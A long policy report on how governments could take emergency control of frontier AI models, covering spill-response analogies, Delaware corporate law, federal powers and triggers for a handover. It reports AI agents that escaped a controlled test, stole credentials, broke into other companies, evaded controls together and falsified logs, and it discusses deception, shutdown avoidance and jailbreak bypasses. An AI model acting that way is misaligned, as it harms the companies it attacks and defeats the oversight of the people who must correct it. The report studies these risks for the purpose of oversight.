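After that night BP had to explain its plans to the scientists, who pressed it on worst cases. On 19 June a new coordinator, Rear Admiral James Watson, made this formal in a letter requiring BP to submit every pending decision on containment for review before acting. On 8 July Admiral Thad Allen, whom the government had put in charge of the national response, told BP that key steps at the well would also need his approval.

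This closer supervision had drawbacks. BP's head of engineering complained that the scientists slowed the work down. Chu's advisers insisted on a pressure gauge that some of the laboratory engineers expected to be of little use, and staff at three laboratories then struggled to interpret readings from a gauge that had probably clogged. But the government also made BP fit its new cap with two sensors accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch (psi), whereas the only sensor on the original equipment could be wrong by 400 psi.

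### The decision to keep the cap closed

BP installed the cap by 12 July. Before BP closed it, the company and the government agreed how they would respond to the pressure inside. A low reading would suggest that oil was escaping into the surrounding rock.

| Pressure with the cap closed | Likely meaning | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | Major damage to the well | Reopen within 6 hours |
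| 6,000 to 7,500 psi | A medium-sized leak, or a depleted reservoir | Keep closed for up to 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | Low risk of a leak | Keep closed for the full 48 hours |

About two hours before the test was due to start on 13 July, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed the test for a day while outside experts examined the risks. BP then had to repair a small leak in the cap before closing the cap on the afternoon of 15 July. The pressure rose to just over 6,600 psi, which was in the uncertain range.

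Chu's advisers met that afternoon and concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen the well. BP heard about this and called Herbst, who had not been at the meeting. He looked at the data and agreed with BP that the cap should stay closed overnight. Cook then reminded the senior officials that the agreed rules allowed 24 hours for a reading like this one, and they accepted his argument.

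A colleague in Houston had sent a phone photograph of the pressure curve to Paul Hsieh, a US Geological Survey scientist in California. Overnight, Hsieh built a model that explained the reading by a reservoir more depleted than anyone had assumed, without a significant leak. The next morning he and BP presented their explanations. The officials kept the cap closed and reviewed the decision every six hours, and BP never had to reopen it.

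In May, BP had been too optimistic and the government could not tell. In July, BP was right and the government's scientists were nearly wrong. Neither side's record supports leaving such decisions to it alone. The rule they had written before the test mattered most, because it gave Hsieh a night to work when the experts in the room wanted to act at once. An authority overseeing the restart of an AI model could similarly agree with the developer beforehand which results would end the trial and how long to wait if they were unclear.

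### Britain's salvage representative

In February 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground near Milford Haven in Wales and lost about 72,000 tonnes of oil. Maritime Journal's *UK marks 25 years of life and vessel-saving SOSREP* describes the many parties involved, including the owner, insurers, salvors, environmental groups and politicians. Lord Donaldson, a retired judge, concluded in a 1999 review that ministers were entitled to information during an operation but "must stand aside, and be seen to stand aside" (Hansard, 2002).

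The government gave the power to one official, the Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention, or SOSREP. *Secretary of State’s power to give safety directions* (2025), by the law firm Ashfords, explains that the SOSREP works for the Maritime and Coastguard Agency but acts outside the department when using the minister's powers. The SOSREP can give orders to shipowners, captains, salvors and harbour authorities. *The SOSREP*, an introduction by the shipping insurer UK P&I Club, adds that the official can offer a damaged ship a port of refuge, which matters because few harbours would volunteer to take a leaking tanker.

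Commercial salvors still do the work. Stephan Hennig, who has held the post, told Royal Museums Greenwich that no country can own enough equipment to do everything itself, so the authorities must make sure the salvors do their job properly. In January 2007 the first representative, Robin Middleton, had the damaged container ship MSC Napoli beached on the Devon coast to stop it breaking up at sea. An elected minister might have found it harder to choose where to beach it. Containers washed ashore and some oil leaked, but salvors removed most of the fuel.

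In Houston, two cabinet secretaries and a White House adviser joined the argument over the cap. If a British-style official, rather than the commerce secretary, had issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic, it would have been easier to believe that the order was about safety. But ministers choose the British representative, which limits this protection, and much of the praise for the role comes from the agency that houses it.

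### What direction power would need in an AI company

An AI developer would need to name the people who would carry out an authority's orders. They should include an incident lead on duty at all hours and the engineers who can control training, inference and security. The authority would also need one person with the final say. Otherwise the company could look for a more sympathetic official, as BP did on 15 July, though that happened to turn out well.

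The authority should line up technical advisers before an emergency and give them contracts, security clearances and some practice on the company's systems. Embedded evaluators could be among them. Others would have to come from rival developers, which employ many of the people who understand frontier models. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, some officials took the advice of BP's competitors "with a grain of salt". The competitors worried about legal consequences and rarely saw confidential data, but they still spotted risks that everyone else had missed. An agreement written in advance could deal with confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The authority would also need its own skilled staff. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill recommended paying offshore safety engineers on a scale similar to the nuclear regulator's.

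These people would need direct access to logs, training records and the meetings where engineers interpret them. A right to ask questions is not enough, because the officials supervising BP often did not know what to ask. The developer should also keep a copy of the logs where its AI agents cannot alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified part of the record in July.

American oil-spill law limits the liability of outsiders who help as the government directs. They pay for resulting damage only if they were grossly negligent or somebody was injured or killed; otherwise, the company responsible for the spill pays. That company gets no such protection, even when it follows orders. An AI law could copy the protection for outsiders to reassure advisers from rival companies.

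The second rule makes sense for the original harm, but a developer might refuse an order its engineers thought dangerous if it had to pay for the consequences. The government could instead pay for any additional harm caused by an order the developer had objected to in writing. British shipping law similarly lets people claim compensation if a direction was not reasonably necessary or did disproportionate harm.

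The oil-spill law also requires whoever is in charge of a ship or facility to report a spill immediately or risk up to five years in prison. Prosecutors cannot use the report against that person, except to prosecute them for lying. An engineer who discovered that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems might report it sooner under a similar rule.

### Where the comparison with a spill fails

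The government had time to learn in 2010 because the well leaked for months, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only days. In an emergency that short, an authority would have to halt the system first, then use its power to direct the developer to oversee the investigation, repairs and gradual restart. This work can take weeks, as it did for both Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, so expert supervision could still be useful.

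BP also wanted the leak to stop. It bought whatever its engineers needed, including, by one contractor's account, a whole machine shop. An AI developer, however, may deny there is an emergency, or want to keep running the model that worries officials. An authority cannot easily direct engineers who are looking for reasons not to comply, and it may not notice if they work slowly.

The oil came from one well, and closing the cap stopped it, but an AI model can be running in several data centres, and a thief may have another copy. American law lets the coordinator direct all private efforts to deal with a serious spill, not only those of the company that caused it. An AI law could let the authority direct cloud providers and other companies that host copies of a model. But if somebody was running a stolen copy on servers abroad, the authority would have no cooperative staff to direct, however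 well it had prepared with the developer.

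## Whether a company can legally bind itself to give up control

A developer could write a handover commitment in a single sentence:

> If the Secretary of Commerce declares in writing that one of our models poses an imminent catastrophic risk, we will follow the Secretary's orders to restrict or halt its deployment, internal use and training for up to 30 days.

An American developer could probably make a binding promise to hand over control in an emergency, but posting the promise on a website would not be enough. The company would need a counterparty that could sue to enforce it, and a good answer to objections from its shareholders.

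American airlines already make promises of this kind through a programme called the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. They contract to provide aircraft to the military in an emergency, and in return they can compete for its peacetime business. The airlines' own crews fly the missions the military assigns. The Defense Department activated the programme in August 2021 to help move people out of Afghanistan. An airline commits only some of its aircraft, whereas the model clause could stop a developer's main product.

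### The board's duty to manage

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are Delaware companies. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's board manages its business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A shareholder could argue that directors cannot give up this role in an ordinary contract.

Delaware's Court of Chancery accepted that argument in February 2024, in a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company. Before selling shares to the public, the bank had agreed to get its founder's written consent for almost every important decision, from borrowing money to adopting a budget. The court held that the consent requirement was invalid. Barnett, Strauss and Leary (2024), in *The New Framework provided by Moelis*, explain that the court first asks whether a contract is about the company's internal governance or about commerce.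 Only a governance contract can break the rule. The court considers seven factors, and they point in different directions for the model clause:

| What the court considers | How the model clause compares | Does it look like governance? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether company law provides for this type of contract | It does not, unless the authority is a shareholder | No |
| Whether the other party is an insider, such as a director or shareholder | The commerce secretary is an outsider | No |
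| Whether the contract controls how insiders use the company's powers | It can stop the board from running a model | Yes |
| Whether there is a clear commercial exchange | The company gets nothing in return | Yes |
| Whether the restrictions protect a commercial deal | The restrictions are the whole purpose | Yes |
| What a court would normally order after a breach | Performance, because damages would be of little use | Yes |
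| How long the contract lasts and whether the company can end it | Each handover is short, but the promise has no end date | Probably |

A court might still treat the clause like any other agreement with a regulator, because the secretary is outside the company. The company could make that more likely by setting an end date for the promise and exchanging it for something valuable, such as a government contract.

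If the court decided that the clause was about governance, it would ask whether the clause substantially limits the directors' freedom to use their own judgement. The company could reply that the clause covers one model for a month, while the Moelis founder had a veto over nearly everything. But a time limit may not be enough to make the clause valid. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2024) reviewed precedents including *Quickturn*, a 1998 case in which the state's Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that would have restricted a newly elected board for six months.

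The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision on 20 January 2026, but only because the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the bank signed the agreement. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the bank could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the agreement was "voidable" and not void from the start. A court can set aside a voidable agreement, but a challenger who waits too long can lose the right to ask. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the terms were lawful, and the law firm Baker Donelson adds that shareholders may still challenge how the bank uses the terms in a particular case. The ruling would hardly help a developer with a new handover commitment, because a shareholder could sue within weeks.

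### Using the charter or a shareholder contract

The safest fix is to put the clause in the charter. According to Barnett and colleagues, a charter can make a rule depend on an outside event, as long as it clearly states how the event affects the rule. An official's declaration of an emergency should qualify as such an event.

Under the Delaware Code, if a charter gives a board's powers to somebody else, that person also takes on the board's duties. A commerce secretary would be unlikely to want a director's duties to Anthropic's shareholders. The charter could avoid this by forbidding the company to run the model while an order is in force, instead of giving the secretary the board's powers.

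Delaware's legislature created another option in 2024, while the Moelis appeal was pending. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of a named person or body. The section does not cover a contract with a regulator that owns no shares.

The government could fix that by acquiring a share in the developer. It has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, as The Cairo Review notes, and in 2025 it obtained a "golden share" in US Steel that gives the president a veto over certain decisions. A developer might reasonably worry that officials would use such a share for purposes other than safety.

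Anthropic could instead make the promise to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already holds a special share. The contract would require Anthropic to obey the secretary's orders, and the trust could sue if Anthropic refused. This would avoid making the government a shareholder, but the trust would have to be willing to sue Anthropic.

Directors would keep their ordinary duties under either option. Barnett and colleagues note that these duties apply even when directors decide whether to perform or break a shareholder contract, and that the contract can penalize only the company. Cautious directors might therefore ask for an exception that lets them refuse an order if they believe obeying it would breach their duties. Such exceptions are common in merger agreements, but here one could let the company avoid its commitment just when it wanted to. It would be better for Congress to protect directors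 who comply in good faith, as it does for directors who consent to a bank takeover.

### Anthropic's trust and its new shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty would help directors defend a decision to accept a costly halt, but it would not force them to accept one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so someone who fears harm from a model but owns no shares cannot sue on this ground. In a listed company, the minimum stake is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

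According to the prospectus, the trust elects a majority of the directors, and Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. A charter amendment needs the board's approval and a shareholder vote, so the founders and the trust's directors could probably adopt a handover clause without the new public shareholders' votes. They could also repeal it later, unless the charter required an outsider's consent.

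Public shareholders could still complain in court that the company had changed the terms on which they invested. The Moelis agreement was public before investors bought shares in the bank, but Anthropic's new shareholders bought theirs in November 2026, when no frontier developer had made a handover commitment.

The trust's power to order a halt is unclear. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that it can stop some company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust seems to act mainly through the directors it chooses, and the agreement governing it is not public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). It also may not be a permanent check, since Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic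 Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule it. So if Anthropic promised to obey the secretary, it would be sensible to give a second party the right to enforce the promise.

### What OpenAI signed with California

OpenAI has already accepted some binding limits. In October 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in the state, including the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what the company agreed to:

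- The safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- When the for-profit's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.
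- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

A day later, Delaware's attorney general announced a decision not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both officials reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI did not meet their conditions.

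The agreement is much stronger than a published safety policy because OpenAI cannot rewrite it alone, and the official who signed it already had legal authority over the nonprofit. The rule about the mission also makes it harder for shareholders to object to a costly halt.

However, the decision to halt stays inside OpenAI. The attorney general can go to court over a broken condition but cannot order the committee to act, and the agreement mentions halting a release, not a training run. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The agreement could become a handover commitment with one more sentence, requiring the committee to order a halt whenever a named authority declares an emergency. But California was able to demand terms in 2025 because OpenAI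 needed something from the state, and that opportunity has passed.

### Who could sue, and how quickly

If a developer only published the model clause, probably nobody could force the developer to honor it, because a contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise for people who reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but a member of the public who merely felt safer would have little chance of enforcing it. The developer could fix this by signing a contract with the authority and getting something in return, such as technical help with its security.

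Even then, the usual remedy for breaking the contract would be money. The authority might lose no money when a developer ignored an order, so a court might award it almost nothing. The contract could set a sum in advance, but American courts enforce such sums only if they are reasonable estimates of the loss and not punishments.

The authority would therefore need a court order. Judges order a company to keep its promise when money damages would be inadequate, and in an emergency they can issue a temporary order within hours. The clause should name a court in advance and state that any breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware judges often give weight to such a statement, though it does not bind them. They are also more willing to order a company to stop something than to supervise complicated work, so a power to stop the company's work would be easier to enforce than a power to direct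 it.

A few hours may still be too long if AI agents are already breaking into another company's systems, so the clause should require the developer to comply with an order before contesting it. The 30 days should start only when the model stops. Otherwise, the developer could use up most of that period in court.

Laws against deception offer a weaker alternative. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It would have to show that the handover promise mattered to customers, and it usually issues a first offender an order about its future conduct instead of a fine. Investors can sue a listed company over false statements that cost them money, but they are more likely to lose money when a developer keeps a promise to stop its product than when it breaks one.

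California's SB 53 provides a more direct route. It requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that put the model clause in its framework could therefore be penalized for ignoring it. But the sum is trivial for a leading developer, and the company could remove the clause before an emergency as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

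### Whether an agency can accept the power

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and a company cannot add to them by consenting. If a developer broke the model clause, the commerce secretary could not fine the developer as though it had broken a regulation. The secretary could at most enforce the clause as a contract, and only if the department had authority to make it.

Agencies use settlements to obtain promises that they could not have required by regulation. But a settlement resolves a dispute over an existing law, and a developer that volunteers to hand over control may not have broken any law.

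The June 2026 executive order on AI would not fill the gap, because it creates only a voluntary framework. But Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that agencies could still offer incentives to take part, and that voluntary standards could later become conditions of government contracts.

A government contract may be the best place for the clause until Congress acts, because agencies have clear authority to set terms for what they buy. The airline programme uses such contracts. A court might still question whether a term restricting a developer's sales to other customers is closely enough related to the purchase.

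A short statute could remove doubt about whether a handover commitment is legally binding by authorising a named agency to accept such commitments and enforce them in court. It could also let the agency compensate a developer for harm that a bad order causes. Without such a provision, federal law generally forbids agencies from promising open-ended payments that Congress has not funded.

### Powers a government may use without consent

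The government can still control a developer that refuses to sign. The Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies. The department's legal position is weakest on whether access to a model counts as an export, a question lawyers raised in June.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is broader in some respects. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept and prioritise contracts necessary for national defence. The government can also use the act to collect information. In 2023, according to The Cairo Review, the Biden administration used it to require developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters.

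The act is mainly for getting companies to produce things, so it is an awkward way to stop a model. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an indirect method in which the government could claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. A literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The method would also do little about a finished model, which needs far less computing power to run than to train.

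The act does not authorise the government to seize a company. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Officials who wanted custody of a model's weights would need authority from another law.

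The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages when they break a contract because they complied with an order under the act. A developer that halted its model under a voluntary clause would not have this protection unless its customer contracts provided it. Most of the act's compulsory powers expire periodically, so an authority cannot assume they will be available.

The president can declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The threat must come largely from abroad. A foreign group using an American model to attack power stations could meet that requirement, but a model that escaped from its developer's own test in California hardly would. The act also exempts most exchanges of information. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020, when they stopped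 the government from banning the video app TikTok.

Because all three laws were written for other purposes, a developer might prefer the model clause, which limits the order to one model and 30 days. But the clause would not stop officials from using their other powers after the order expires.

### Constitutional objections

A developer could raise the same objections to a compulsory order as to a statute authorising one. The strength of those objections depends mainly on whether the government stops a model or takes it.

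The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A 30-day halt probably would not count as a taking. During the Second World War the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more urgent production, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that it did not owe the owners compensation. In 2002 the court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically requiring payment. Taking custody of the weights is more likely to count, because the court has held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods and that trade secrets can be property. The requirement to pay would not necessarily prevent a seizure, but it could make one extremely expensive.

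The due process objection is that a company should get notice and a hearing before it loses valuable rights. Courts accept a later hearing if the danger is urgent. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger, partly because the owner could quickly ask for relief. The model clause doesn't provide for a hearing, and it should give the developer one within about five days while the order stays in force. A company can waive its right to an earlier hearing by contract, but the waiver would be less likely to hold up in court if officials had used threats to get the company to sign.

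Free speech is harder to assess, because courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers. The government's position would be strongest if it halted a model because of the model's actions, such as breaking into computers. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold the app. The Court accepted the government's national security reasons even though the law affected users' speech.

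A developer would have a better case if an order stopped it from publishing weights or research, since courts are very suspicious of bans on publication. Its case would be strongest if officials were punishing it for its political views. The model clause could reduce the risk of such punishment by requiring the secretary to give written reasons that concern only the danger. Even so, a developer should not waive its right to challenge an order as retaliation.

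### Joint commitments and antitrust law

Developers may be unwilling to sign unless their rivals do too, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They cited public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders as evidence of an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

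An agreement between competitors may be hard to prove. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and competitors can reach similar opinions independently. Companies also have broad freedom to lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition.

A real agreement among developers to slow down would be riskier, even if their motives were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to delay their models would be relying on a similar argument.

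Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable if the subject of the talks is clear. Developers can probably share methods for detecting dangerous behaviour without a waiver, but they would need more legal protection to agree on how long they will all stop training. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

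A developer that signs the model clause with the government does not make an agreement with a competitor. Several developers could separately sign identical clauses, and the secretary could then issue the same order to each. The companies should avoid negotiating the terms with one another or making their promises depend on one another, because a court could see that as an agreement between rivals made through the government.

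The Defense Production Act has a procedure that would let AI developers plan together. The government can invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement if it finds a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it. The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the purpose, and federal officials supervise the meetings. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust suits and, in an emergency, against some claims for breach of contract. Unlike most of the act, these provisions do not need periodic renewal.

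The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A similar agreement could let AI developers decide in advance how to halt models together, restore them in stages and keep essential users supplied. It would more clearly cover a cyberattack on critical infrastructure than a model that deceived its developer. In the second case, the government would have to explain the connection to national defence.

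### Orders from two countries

A developer that operates in several countries may receive different orders about the same model. If the US government orders a complete halt and the UK government orders only a limit on access, the company can obey both by halting the model. The orders conflict when obeying one government means disobeying another. For example, the Pentagon might require a developer to keep a model running for military work while a European authority orders the data centre hosting it to close. Or a foreign regulator might demand technical details that American export controls forbid the company to send.

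When two countries give a company conflicting orders, no general rule decides which takes priority. American courts weigh the interests of both countries but sometimes enforce American orders even when compliance would break foreign law. The European Union forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and China has rules that can have a similar effect. A contract with one government cannot release a developer from its duties to another.

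The model clause could still reduce the problem by requiring the developer to tell both authorities about a conflict immediately, obey the order wherever it lawfully can, and follow the stricter order unless a law compels it to keep the AI model running. A general exception for "applicable law" would be too broad, because a reluctant company could look for a government willing to issue a contrary order. Governments would do better to agree beforehand which of them takes the lead.

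### Weights held by cloud providers

A developer may not control every copy of its model, even in its own country. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, runs models from several developers in accounts that those developers cannot access. To keep a promise to halt a model, Anthropic would also need the right to make Amazon stop serving it.

The Cairo Review expects control over releases to depend on developers, cloud providers and governments together, but the model clause covers only the developer. To cover cloud providers too, the developer could change its licence so that a provider's right to run the model ends automatically when the secretary issues an order. The provider should also sign the commitment, so that the authority could sue it directly instead of relying on the developer to enforce the licence.

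Cloud providers would probably want protection from their customers' claims when a model is shut down. They might also run copies of the model in countries whose courts would not enforce an American order. But it would be valuable for providers to sign even if every developer intended to cooperate, because a provider could switch off a model that its developer refused to stop or could not stop.

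## Choosing the conditions that trigger a handover

The model clause takes effect when the commerce secretary declares an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not specify what evidence the secretary needs. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers who want kill switches have also left it dangerously unclear when using one would be justified. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds in company policies for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

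### Six kinds of trigger

The most obvious trigger is harm that has already happened. A clause might apply only after an AI system has killed at least 10 people or done at least $100 million of damage, which is one of the tests in the AI Kill Switch Act. This trigger is hard to dispute but comes too late for the victims. It also fails when the developer can see the danger but not the result. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stolen model weights. California's SB 53 counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never learn what the thief did with the model.

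A trigger based on measured capability gives earlier warning. The clause could apply once a model, in two separate tests, finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a well-protected system without human help. Developers' safety policies already rely on such thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, concedes that they are hard to set and evaluate for advanced cyber risks. Capability thresholds are also a poor fit for a temporary handover, because a model that can break into systems today will still be able to do so in 30 days. A capability trigger makes more sense when combined with a second condition, such as a missing safeguard.

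Conduct triggers depend on what the model does, such as continuing to work or interfering with the stop mechanism after an authorised employee orders it to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The laboratory evidence for such behaviour has been fairly weak. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and found none that gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. But those studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into real companies. A conduct trigger should describe an act rather than a motive, because logs can show that a model ignored a stop command but can rarely prove that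 it was scheming.

The fourth kind of trigger is the failure of a safeguard, whatever the cause. For example, an agent might connect to the internet during a test that should be offline, or a user might find a way past a model's filters. Such failures can happen well before any harm, but they are common and often trivial, so this trigger needs a way to grade their severity.

A developer could also trigger the handover by requesting it. The clause might let the company ask the authority to take over when it cannot confirm within six hours that every copy of a dangerous model has stopped running. Nobody would then need to prove an emergency. But a company that fears losing control of its product will probably ask late or not at all.

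Finally, an authority can declare an emergency. This covers dangers that nobody foresaw, but it relies on an official's judgement, so legislators may want to limit it. Anthropic has lobbied Congress for a draft bill that would limit it, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it put at least 50 people at imminent risk of death or serious harm, or risked at least $1 billion of property damage. Officials and the company could still disagree about how likely the harm is. China has taken a broader approach. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

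Some triggers could work without an official's decision. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A machine can detect an ignored stop command or a forbidden network connection within seconds, but people usually have to establish that a model has caused a death or that a threat is imminent.

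### Tools for grading an event

The *Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grades a loss of control by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. It distinguishes three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
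- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A loss of about $1.4 billion separates the first two. Stix and colleagues took this figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The least costly of the 12 would cause about $30 billion in losses, so none counted as a deviation. They used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph shows only one measurement.

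These degrees could discourage officials from raising the alarm over minor incidents. But they would have done little to help OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, who had to decide whether to stop a test long before anyone could estimate the damage. Based on what is publicly known, even the attack on Hugging Face counts only as a deviation.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) instead matches the response to an incident's cause and scale. An accidental loss of control arises from how systems interact, for example when many agents begin to coordinate faster than people can follow. This kind of incident calls for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that staff can quickly reset, like the halts that stop share trading in a crash. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people in charge. Officials then escalate in steps, keeping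 each step in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

The framework has three classes of response: Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre, Class 1 restricts networks or computing power more widely, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people. A handover commitment would mostly operate at Class 0, because a developer can hand over only what it controls. The distinction between accidents and adversaries is harder to apply. Nobody planned the coordination among OpenAI's agents in July, which suggests an accident, but many of the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types can overlap. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, so it helps more with deciding how strongly to act than when.

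The Institute for Security and Technology proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases with measurable harm, strategic concealment or at least three of the seven warning signs. The July attack could arguably fit either level, because it began in a controlled test but the agents stole credentials, evaded controls together and falsified records. A trigger based on these levels would have to specify that a test stops counting as controlled once an agent escapes the test environment.

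Gomez and colleagues come closest to a usable set of triggers. Applying eight criteria to ten incidents, they escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. Three types of event lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. Another criterion groups incidents that share a cause, which matters when each one looks too small to report. European rules on computer failures at financial firms already do this. Ten is a small sample, though, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have graded the incidents differently.

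### A scale for jailbreaks

After the June dispute, Anthropic complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic is drafting with its partners, asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different targets or types of attack does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
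- How easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

The answer to the first question depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

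If Anthropic's tests on weaker models were right, the Amazon report would probably score CJS-0. But Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, so they would presumably have scored the report higher. Using the scale, the two sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about the first question, which a neutral tester could have investigated. The scale itself is not neutral, since Anthropic helped write it after the dispute and it gives decisive weight to the argument Anthropic had made. The draft also doesn't specify the level at which a government should step in.

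### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate trigger will mostly produce false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that one alert period in 1,000 contains a real emergency. A test catches 95% of the emergencies and wrongly fires in 1% of the other periods. These rates are invented, because nobody knows the true ones. Over 100,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
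|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
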